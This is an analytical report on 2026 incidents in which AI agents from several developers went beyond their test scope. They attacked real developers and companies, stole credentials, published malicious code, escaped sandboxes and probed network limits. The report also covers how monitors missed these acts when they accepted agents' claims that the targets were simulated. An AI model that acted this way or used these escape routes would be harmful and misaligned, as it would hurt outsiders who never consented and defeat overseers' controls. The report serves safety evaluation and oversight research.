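|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
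| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 6.6% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14% |

The last column gives 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula except in the row with no events. If the runs are independent, about 95 per cent of such intervals will contain the true rate.

Suppose the true rate for the five models with no events is *p*. The chance that all 44 runs are clean is then (1 − *p*)⁴⁴, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 6.6 per cent. Higher rates are therefore hard to reconcile with the result, but it is consistent with lower rates, including the 2.9 per cent observed for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 44 clean runs therefore don't show that these models are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

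The 6.6 per cent limit also applies only to the average rate across the five models. If they shared the 44 runs about equally, each had about nine, and nine clean runs rule out only rates above about 28 per cent. A model as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would have nine clean runs about 12 per cent of the time.

The evidence that Mythos 5 was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger. If both had the same true rate and the runs were independent, a split at least as uneven as nine runs to one would occur only about 2 per cent of the time.

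The overall rate of 8.2 per cent, used earlier as a base rate, depends heavily on which models AISI ran most. If each of the seven models had been run equally often, with its observed rate unchanged, the overall rate would have been 3.4 per cent. A company that uses one model needs the rate for that model, preferably measured on the kind of work the company does.

The measured rate also depends on what counts as an event. In AISI's earlier study, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of tests, over four times its rate in the July runs. But that study counted any attempt to go out of scope, whereas the July count included only action on the live internet.

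### Runs that affected one another

The July runs were not independent. One Mythos 5 agent deliberately left its GitHub credentials where other agents on the same challenge could find them, and later added instructions for working together. Other agents used what it had left. The only GPT-5.6 Sol run with unsanctioned actions also involved a credential left by another company's agent. Without the first few runs, some of the others might have had no unsanctioned actions.

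AISI had also made mistakes in the task instructions for a number of the runs, which may have been a shared cause. Ten affected runs may therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent events would.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the size of each group of related runs and *r* is the correlation within a group. For example, if the runs came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the divisor would be 2.8 and the 122 runs would count as about 44 independent runs. The interval around 8.2 per cent would then widen to roughly 3 to 20 per cent. The true correlation could be higher or lower.

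Such corrections don't solve the problem that all the runs took place on two ranges within a few days. Another thousand runs on them would give a more precise rate for those ranges, but not for a hospital's network.

The related runs are still useful evidence, because agents that work for the same company can also find one another's passwords and notes. A rate measured on carefully separated agents could therefore be too low for such agents.

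### One alert and ten affected runs

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. Staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier.

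This is the only alert that AISI describes. AISI later counted the affected runs by having software and experts review the records of all 122 runs. By AISI's account, live monitoring caught one affected run in ten. The single alert was enough to end the incident because staff stopped the whole evaluation, which OpenAI's staff had not done after their first alert in June.

The alert also depended on the agent's use of Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. Without Tor, its traffic might have looked like the tool downloads AISI had allowed. AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

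By then the open-source project's main protection was a maintainer who had never agreed to take part in a test. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not a technical barrier.

If live monitoring missed most of the affected runs in July, it may have missed others in earlier tests. AISI has therefore scanned about 40,000 past transcripts containing close to four million messages. If the search found nothing and never missed a case, the true rate of affected runs would probably be below 0.0075 per cent (three divided by 40,000). If it found nothing but could recognise only half of all cases, that upper limit would double to 0.015 per cent.

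Even a clean result would be an average over many models and tasks, though, so it would be weak evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves on a hard range. A search can also miss incidents. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the first search of its own records missed a set of transcripts containing another intrusion.

AISI also planned an independent review by METR, but AISI's list of publications up to 26 October does not include one. The detailed follow-ups published that month came from AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which trained the main model involved.

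### Wrong instructions and missing rules

AISI's mistakes in the task instructions led some agents to believe, wrongly, that they could solve the challenge only by going out of scope. This situation resembles the impossible tasks that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. The mistakes probably made the behaviour more common, but they can't fully explain it, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

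Another possible cause is the lack of rules about using the internet. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, and that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. It had not previously been clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

The lack of an explicit ban is a weak excuse for the most serious case. The instructions said which networks the agents could attack, and a human tester with the same list would not assume she could deceive strangers just because nobody had forbidden it. The excuse is better for opening an account with an outside service, because AISI expected the agents to use the internet to get tools.

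### Did the agent think its targets were real?

If the Mythos 5 agent thought that the developers were characters in an exercise, the attempt may be weak evidence of what it would knowingly do to a real person. AISI's first analysis found mixed evidence about what the agent believed. iTnews quotes reasoning in which the agent considered it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test.

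AISI (2026) studied the question again in October. According to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. The attack rate did not fall when they repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

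The model often agreed that an attack would cause harm and then carried one out. It also sometimes gave invalid reasons for thinking the targets were simulated, but never for thinking they were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards letting the model continue with its approach. If the model had simply been confused, it would probably have made some mistakes in the other direction too.

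Anthropic ran a similar experiment, restarting models from one point in the July transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83 per cent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

The 83 per cent applies only to agents that have already reached that point. The overall rate is 83 per cent multiplied by the share of runs that get there. If one run in 43 does, for instance, the overall rate is about 2 per cent. The replays are better evidence about the difference between models, since they all started from the same point.

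Neither experiment fully shows what the model thought. An agent that reads an unusually emphatic note about a real person may take the note as a sign that it is being tested. AISI accepts that models may act differently when they notice they are in a simulation or an alignment test, and that written reasoning alone can't establish what caused an action.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

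Recent Claude models are often aware that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's figures from a method that examines a model's internal workings as well as its text. Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43 per cent of automated audit transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even whether it makes the behaviour look better or worse.

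The excuse that a target is simulated also makes monitoring harder. The excuse is nearly always true in a cyber range, so a monitor that accepts it will raise few false alarms but will miss an attack on a real person. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged the July behaviour, because the model's reasoning justified it. The company also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Both statements can be true if another monitor would have caught it, perhaps by checking where the agent's traffic was going.

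### GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

In September, AISI reported how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had behaved in a simulation before the model's public release. The simulation involved no live systems, and AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that the agent received a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, so the permitted routes seemed not to work from the start.

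GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside its scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

These percentages would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48, although the sample sizes could be different. If each model had 48 independent runs, the intervals would be about 18 to 43 per cent for Astra and 2 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero cases in 48 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, so the result would not show that GPT-5.5 was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

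AISI also tested clearer instructions that limited the scope to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. The lack of such a rule in July may therefore have contributed to the behaviour, but adding one would probably not have prevented it entirely.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks, so the 29.2 per cent figure is more relevant to agents that work unattended than to agents whose users answer their questions.

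By contrast, OpenAI describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent, according to figures quoted in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. Socket objects that OpenAI left the unfavourable independent findings out of its launch announcement, though OpenAI included them in Astra's system card.

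Astra may respect boundaries on most tasks but look for a way round them when the permitted routes have failed, so a company choosing between the two models would need to know how often its own agents get stuck. Astra's greater skill may also explain part of the gap in AISI's results, because a weaker model can attempt an attack and fail to finish it. Skill probably does not explain the whole gap, since AISI found that Astra also carried out the individual attack activities, such as creating fake identities, at a higher rate.

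### From a simulated rate to a real one

AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results. Suppose an agent treats a share *t* of the runs as a test. The measured rate is then a mixture:

measured rate = *t* × rate when it treats the run as a test + (1 − *t*) × rate when it treats the run as real

If *t* is 10 per cent, a measured rate of 29.2 per cent means the rate in the runs treated as real is between 21 and 32 per cent. If *t* is 50 per cent, that rate could be from 0 to 58 per cent. Running the simulation more times would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from not knowing how the agent's behaviour changes.

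An agent that suspects a safety test may behave better than usual, while one that thinks nobody can be hurt may attack more freely, and Mythos 5 justified its attacks that way. But Mythos 5 attacked as often when told that its targets were real, so one can't assume that simulations mainly exaggerate how readily agents attack.

The share of completed attacks also depends on how the simulated people respond. In an attack that Punto Informatico describes, the simulated reviewer was fooled into approving the malicious code, whereas the real maintainer refused it in July. The share of runs in which an agent attempts an attack would be a better guide to its propensity to attack, because it does not depend on how easily the reviewer is fooled.

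The simulation is most useful for comparing models under the same conditions and for showing that explicit rules sometimes fail. AISI concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt such behaviour outside a simulation, and does not present 29.2 per cent as a forecast for real networks. It also notes that a test based on past incidents will not reveal kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown.

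### Measuring skill with the internet off

A test without open internet access may underestimate what a model can do, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools. But open access puts outsiders at risk without their consent. Giving agents only a limited route to downloads can also be unsafe, since OpenAI's agents escaped through a server meant for that purpose.

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. After July, it decided that testers must justify internet access each time. Anthropic confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

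A later test suggests that closed ranges can still measure advanced skills. In December, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran every attempt without internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Like scores of zero, perfect scores leave the true success rate uncertain, and 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a rate as low as about 78 per cent.

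A network misconfiguration in this test let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they started with more access than AISI had intended.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range also had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to alarms. The test therefore measured how far an agent could get without human defenders trying to stop it. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security design, warned against reading the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team.

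## Intrusions discovered weeks or months later

UK AISI received its alert three days after its agents first went out of scope. Anthropic and OpenAI learned of other intrusions weeks or months late, by searching old records rather than from an alarm. They began those searches only after the Hugging Face breach.

### Dates and damage

All dates are in 2026.

| Agent | Action | Discovery | Discovered by | Victim told | Harm |
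|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | January | August | Anthropic | | Gained administrator access to an outside system, collected credentials and read one person's details |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | April or later | 24 July | Anthropic | 27 July | Copied a company's credentials and user data, and deleted a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | April or later | 24 July | Anthropic | 27 July | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems, and entered a security company's database |
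| Research model (Anthropic) | April or later | 24 July | Anthropic | 27 July | Broke into one company's application |
| Gemini (Google) | May | | | | Entered three companies' systems |
| Research agent (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI | 10 September | Opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal |
| Meta's agent | | | | | Reached an outside organisation's systems |

A blank cell does not mean that a company withheld the date. The Gemini case was confirmed in September, about four months after it happened, but Google may have known earlier. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent at Meta escaped its test environment, and dates the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to July and August. Anthropic's began months earlier, so August is probably when Meta's case became public, not when it happened.

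### Anthropic's search of its old tests

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review and stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. By the next day it had found three intrusions among 141,006 runs. Finding them took only about a day, so most of the delay came from nobody having looked. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, drew the same conclusion in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson's *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, and added that nobody knows how widespread such hacking by AI is.

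Anthropic tried to contact all three victims on 27 July. When it published its account three days later, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

The first search missed a fourth case. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set in which the model had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. In one transcript, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abandon the task, but a configuration error made the command fail. It tried to quit seven more times but also looked for other ways to finish, which led it into an outsider's machine. Someone monitoring the run live could have stopped it before it did any harm.

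Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as severe.

Finding all four known cases is limited evidence that the search was thorough. A search with only a 47 per cent chance of finding each case would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time, if the chances were independent. Anthropic also knew about the four cases beforehand, and the result does not show how many milder cases there were.

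The known cases also looked worse on further review. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data. Its September assessment adds that the model changed records, deleted a user's account and copied chat histories. In July, Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped when it realised its target was real. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the same model backed away only about 5.5 per cent of the time.

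### The Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent in the Medicare case was researching medical spending at someone's request, not taking a hacking test, and it had ordinary reasons to visit the statistics portal of Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

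The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run instructions on the Medicare server through its public reporting page. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. Its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials.

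The Australian government called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and opened its own forensic investigation. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said in September that the agents' contacts with three other websites, including the Institute's, appeared "entirely normal". The later timeline is less reassuring because it includes a failed attempt to get non-public data from the Institute. A count of successful intrusions would omit that attempt, although it is some evidence of the agent's propensity to attempt them.

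The delay had several parts:

- Up to 55 days passed before OpenAI's security team recorded the intrusion, which it found in a review of billions of training and test runs.
- At least another 29 days passed before OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare.
- The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.
- It took nine days from the email for the news to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

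At least a third of the 84 days between the intrusion and the email came after OpenAI had discovered the intrusion, and a better monitor could not have shortened that part. Anthropic contacted its first three victims within three days of finding the intrusions, though it had far fewer cases to sort through. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also cover why the government's systems had missed the breach.

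### Harm that nobody has found

If a company works out a catch rate from its own past incidents, it can count only the harm that somebody eventually found:

- measured catch rate = caught at the time ÷ (caught at the time + found later)
- true catch rate = caught at the time ÷ (caught at the time + found later + never found)

The total number of harmful runs can't be smaller than the number found, so the measured catch rate is either right or too high. Suppose a monitor caught 60 harmful runs and a later review found 20 that it had missed. The company would have measured a rate of 100 per cent before the review and 75 per cent after it. If the review found only half of the missed runs, the monitor missed 40 and the true rate is 60 per cent. If the review found a quarter, the monitor missed 80 and the true rate is 43 per cent.

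Until 23 July, Anthropic knew of no intrusion that its checks had missed. By September it knew of four, none of which it had caught at the time. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, which automatically removed it in less than an hour. But Anthropic learned of the attack only when it searched its own transcripts.

Tests on past incidents, like the one OpenAI ran after July, can only include incidents that somebody found, and these may be easier to detect than the rest. Tests that use planted attacks avoid this bias.

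The undiscovered cases may be mostly trivial, since serious damage tends to attract attention, but a severe intrusion can also go unnoticed. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that OpenAI gives priority to the most severe effects on outsiders and had found nothing as serious as the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI is sorting cases correctly, later discoveries should tend to be milder. However, while an agent that wipes a database will probably be noticed within hours, one that copies it may leave everything working. The company whose user data Opus 4.7 copied also had an account deleted, yet Anthropic found the intrusion by reading its own records.

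### A boundary in the wrong place

All four Anthropic intrusions happened in tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the instructions wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. The instructions also didn't list which systems were in scope. In the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real business, which the model found online and attacked.

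A monitor that has the same wrong information as the agent may approve the attack. For example, if both are told that the network is sealed when it isn't, the monitor may conclude that every machine the agent can reach belongs to the exercise and that breaking into it is the task. The monitor could then miss the theft of a real company's data, even if it has an excellent catch rate for the harms it knows about.

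Anthropic ran several of its existing safeguards over the records of the first three intrusions to see what they would have done. The results show how much depended on what each one took to be allowed:

- A monitor that reads transcripts after the event flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because, as in the UK case, it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent.
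- The filter that checks actions in Anthropic's coding product before they run would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the last run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the filter's instructions told it not to block.
- The cyber classifiers flagged more than 40 per cent of the steps in every run, including many before the model reached the internet. Like OpenAI's, they would have blocked the test itself.

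Clearly marking a real system as off limits helped with at least one model. When Anthropic replayed moments from the Opus 4.7 attack, the model interacted with the real company's system about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old barely changed this (67 per cent). A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and those interactions were mostly harmless reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model already knew that the company was real but had not been clearly told that it was off limits.

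Mythos 5 was harder to stop. As in AISI's experiment, clearer evidence that the target was real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous, and only then did the model stop. Clear boundaries are therefore worth setting, but somebody also has to check that they match the actual environment. This is fairly easy in a supposedly sealed test, because a single successful connection to a public address proves that something is wrong, whatever the agent says about it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet routes beforehand, or watching the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

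That check would not have worked for the Medicare agent, which needed the web for its research. Its monitor would have had to distinguish an ordinary request to a public statistics page from one that made the server run commands. A rule about which websites the agent could visit would probably have allowed both requests.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

In November, a claim was still circulating that OpenAI and Anthropic might be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches by their agents. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* repeats it without naming a source. It seems to come from *Scoop*, an Axios article by Mills (26 September 2026) that relied on unnamed sources and made a weaker claim.

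Mills wrote of tens of thousands of "incidents" in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included both failed and successful attempts, and some came from red-team tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Her sources expected the total to grow.

Tests alone could produce a number of this size. Mills cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs on tasks it could not solve any other way. At that rate, two million such runs would produce 30,000 incidents without affecting any outsiders.

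The companies themselves have confirmed much smaller figures. Anthropic has disclosed four intrusions in its own tests. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for more, according to The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

Inc. Russia reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over at least 80 incidents, most of them not previously public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, and no court has yet tested the state's count.

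None of these totals can serve as a base rate, which would require the number of runs behind each. They also count different things, since the 100 are organisations, the 80 are alleged incidents, and the tens of thousands include both tests and real use. Some of the notified organisations may not have suffered a break-in, because OpenAI's review also covers spam-like activity, such as its agents leaving messages for one another on a chemistry teacher's website.

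## The safeguards added after July and the September training incident

After the July intrusions, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all cut back what their agents could reach and tried to stop them sooner. None of the three could count on its agents to stay within scope, so most of the new measures limit what an agent is able to do, regardless of its inclinations. In September, an agent at OpenAI got past one of these limits.

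### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI designed its new research network on the assumption that an agent may take over any one machine or service, perhaps through a previously unknown flaw. High-risk code written by a model must now run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the code from the real one. Two independent sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the whole group of servers, are in place so that one should still work if the other fails.

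High-risk work is not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another machine. In July, agents got online through the package server. Closing one route through that server early that month kept them offline only briefly, so OpenAI is now isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services themselves. Agents that need web pages can get them from a stored copy.

OpenAI has also widened its monitoring. According to its August blog post, it requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, roughly every word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and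 any available reasoning. OpenAI is also adding decoys to its network. An agent has no legitimate reason to touch a decoy, so an alarm from one is less likely to be false than an alarm about a network scan during a hacking test.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system identifies a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before July, a run continued unless staff had a reason to stop it. The new rule might have changed the 27 June decision to let the hacking test continue, though staff could still have called the alarm false because scanning was part of the test.

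Many of the safeguards were unfinished when OpenAI published them. The company was still building a tool to halt evaluations quickly and a system to end them if nobody answered an alert. It described fully automatic shutdown as a goal.

### Anthropic and AISI

Anthropic and AISI made similar changes, but with more emphasis on how testers set up each evaluation.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
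| Internet access | None for high-risk work | None by default in cyber tests, with some exceptions | Only when testers can justify it |
| Response to an alarm | Staff investigate, and pause serious cases they cannot clear | A classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions |
| Unsolvable tasks | Training rewards agents for reporting them or stopping safely | Testers confirm that each task has a solution | Extra checks that the intended route works |

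Anthropic admitted on 31 August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new classifier checks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. It acts before a command runs, so an attack it recognises does no damage while staff decide what to do.

A false alarm from this classifier is more disruptive than one from an ordinary monitor because it ends the task. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless actions, and its errors were independent, about 2 per cent of runs with 200 harmless actions would end early.

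Anthropic also built a version of the classifier for training, and says it modified this version to avoid encouraging the model to evade detection.

Anthropic's new rules for outside testers address the mistakes behind its own intrusions. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because a wrong description can make an agent think that a real system is part of the exercise. They should also give the monitor the test's scope and check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. Beforehand, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.

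That last check is weakest for the kind of model a control evaluation assumes. A model with the goal of escaping later could find a gap and not report it. Testers could partly guard against this by leaving a known gap in the sandbox and checking whether the model reports it.

Anthropic ran automated monitors over its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox. It found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

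AISI's changes are based on the principle that containment should not depend on the agent choosing to respect its limits. It now wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and to limit in advance how far it could get.

### 160 actions an hour

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 recorded actions over about 4.5 days, or roughly 160 an hour. Even if a monitor caught the first harmful action immediately, agents working at that rate would take about 160 actions before anyone stopped them if staff used the full hour allowed by OpenAI's two half-hour limits. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs, enough for about 900 actions at the same rate.

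An hour could easily contain many more than 160 actions, since the recorded total is a minimum and they did not come at a steady pace. The rate also rises with the number of agents. If 700 agents each issued one command a minute, they would issue 42,000 in an hour.

Narrower access reduces the damage those actions can do. Suppose an agent takes 160 actions in an hour and one in 20 succeeds, which gives eight successes. If the agent has a password to a company's live servers and each success costs £5,000, the total is £40,000. If it can reach only one machine with disposable copies of the files and each success costs £50, the total is £400. To achieve the same reduction by responding faster, the company would have to stop the agent with the password within 36 seconds, assuming the damage builds up evenly over the hour.

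In the expected-harm formula, a faster response reduces only the harm from attacks that someone stops. Narrower access also reduces the harm from attacks that everyone misses, as long as the limits on access hold.

### The agent that reached the internet on 20 September

OpenAI's training environment was supposed to have no live internet access, but on 20 September an agent there got past a network restriction. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent had been asked to find information about a person who had published a blog post. It could search only a stored copy of the web.

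When the search tool returned unrelated results, the agent guessed that the task came from a public test. It found that test's questions in the stored copy and looked through them for the answer. When this didn't work, it began testing its network access and eventually got a reply from an outside chatbot. It then sent the chatbot 18 more questions, four of which asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

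Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) describes the incident as less severe than earlier ones. The agent had sent questions to a public service, whereas July's agents had taken over another company's servers.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Business Standard adds that the failed automatic stop caused confusion about whether the run should have ended.

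OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. It also abandoned the training run in question and planned a new one with better alignment training. The pause was broader than the one in August, when the company stopped only some aspects of training, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

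Training appears to have resumed by the autumn. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger containment under which the company was resuming frontier training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes frontier training as ongoing, with no live internet access. It is less clear whether all the paused evaluations and other work restarted at the same time.

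### Did the new measures fail?

They worked in part:

| Safeguard | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|
| Block on live internet access | Failed |
| Alert within 30 minutes | Worked within 15 minutes |
| Automatic stop | Failed |
| Pause by staff within another 30 minutes | Took about two and a half hours |
| Training that penalised the behaviour | Did not prevent it |

Staff clearly missed the 30-minute limit if OpenAI classed this as one of its most serious alerts. Confusion over the automatic stop may be one reason. Staff who are meant to back up an automatic stop may respond more slowly when it fails, because they expect it to end dangerous runs and assume a run is safe when it doesn't act.

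The network failure is harder to classify because OpenAI's August plan already called for two independent layers around high-risk and untrusted code. After the incident, OpenAI added blocking controls at two independent layers and said that either one would have prevented the access. Either OpenAI had not fully applied the plan to this training environment, or both planned layers had the same gap.

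An unfinished rollout is plausible, since Help Net Security reported in August that many workloads were still waiting to move to upgraded environments. But OpenAI had said it would assess each workload before letting it resume, so if it assessed this one, it missed the gap.

The response was still much faster than in July. The September run ended within about three hours, whereas the July agents had been online for 11 days when OpenAI began stopping them. But an agent working at the average rate of the Hugging Face attack could take nearly 500 actions in three hours, so the smaller harm in September may be due more to the agent's goal than to how soon staff stopped it.

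By November, OpenAI had made its stopping mechanism faster. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes research systems that stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An agent taking 160 actions an hour would take only one or two in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start with the instruction. If the alert takes 15 minutes, as it might have in September, the agent will already have taken about 40 actions, and most of the remaining delay would come from detection.

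### A safety case before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI already had one for the September run, which depended on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but detection alone did not end the run.

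On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The proposed guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that is hard to predict.

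A safety case for a training run is difficult to make because the model changes during the run. In one of the runs that produced July's research model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply as training went on. A safety case based on the model's behaviour at the start would have been out of date by the end, so somebody would have to keep testing the model and be ready to stop the run.

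Evidence that containment works would have to include serious attempts to escape. OpenAI now uses its strongest models to make these attempts. Its October post says the models found, among other things, escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between isolated tasks. Closing these gaps makes the system safer but does not show how many remain.

Suppose the models make another 1,000 attempts and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of up to about 0.3 per cent would still fit that result. In a training run of a million tasks, with an escape attempt in 1 per cent of them, that rate would mean about 30 escapes. If the models doing the testing hold back, the 0.3 per cent limit is too low.

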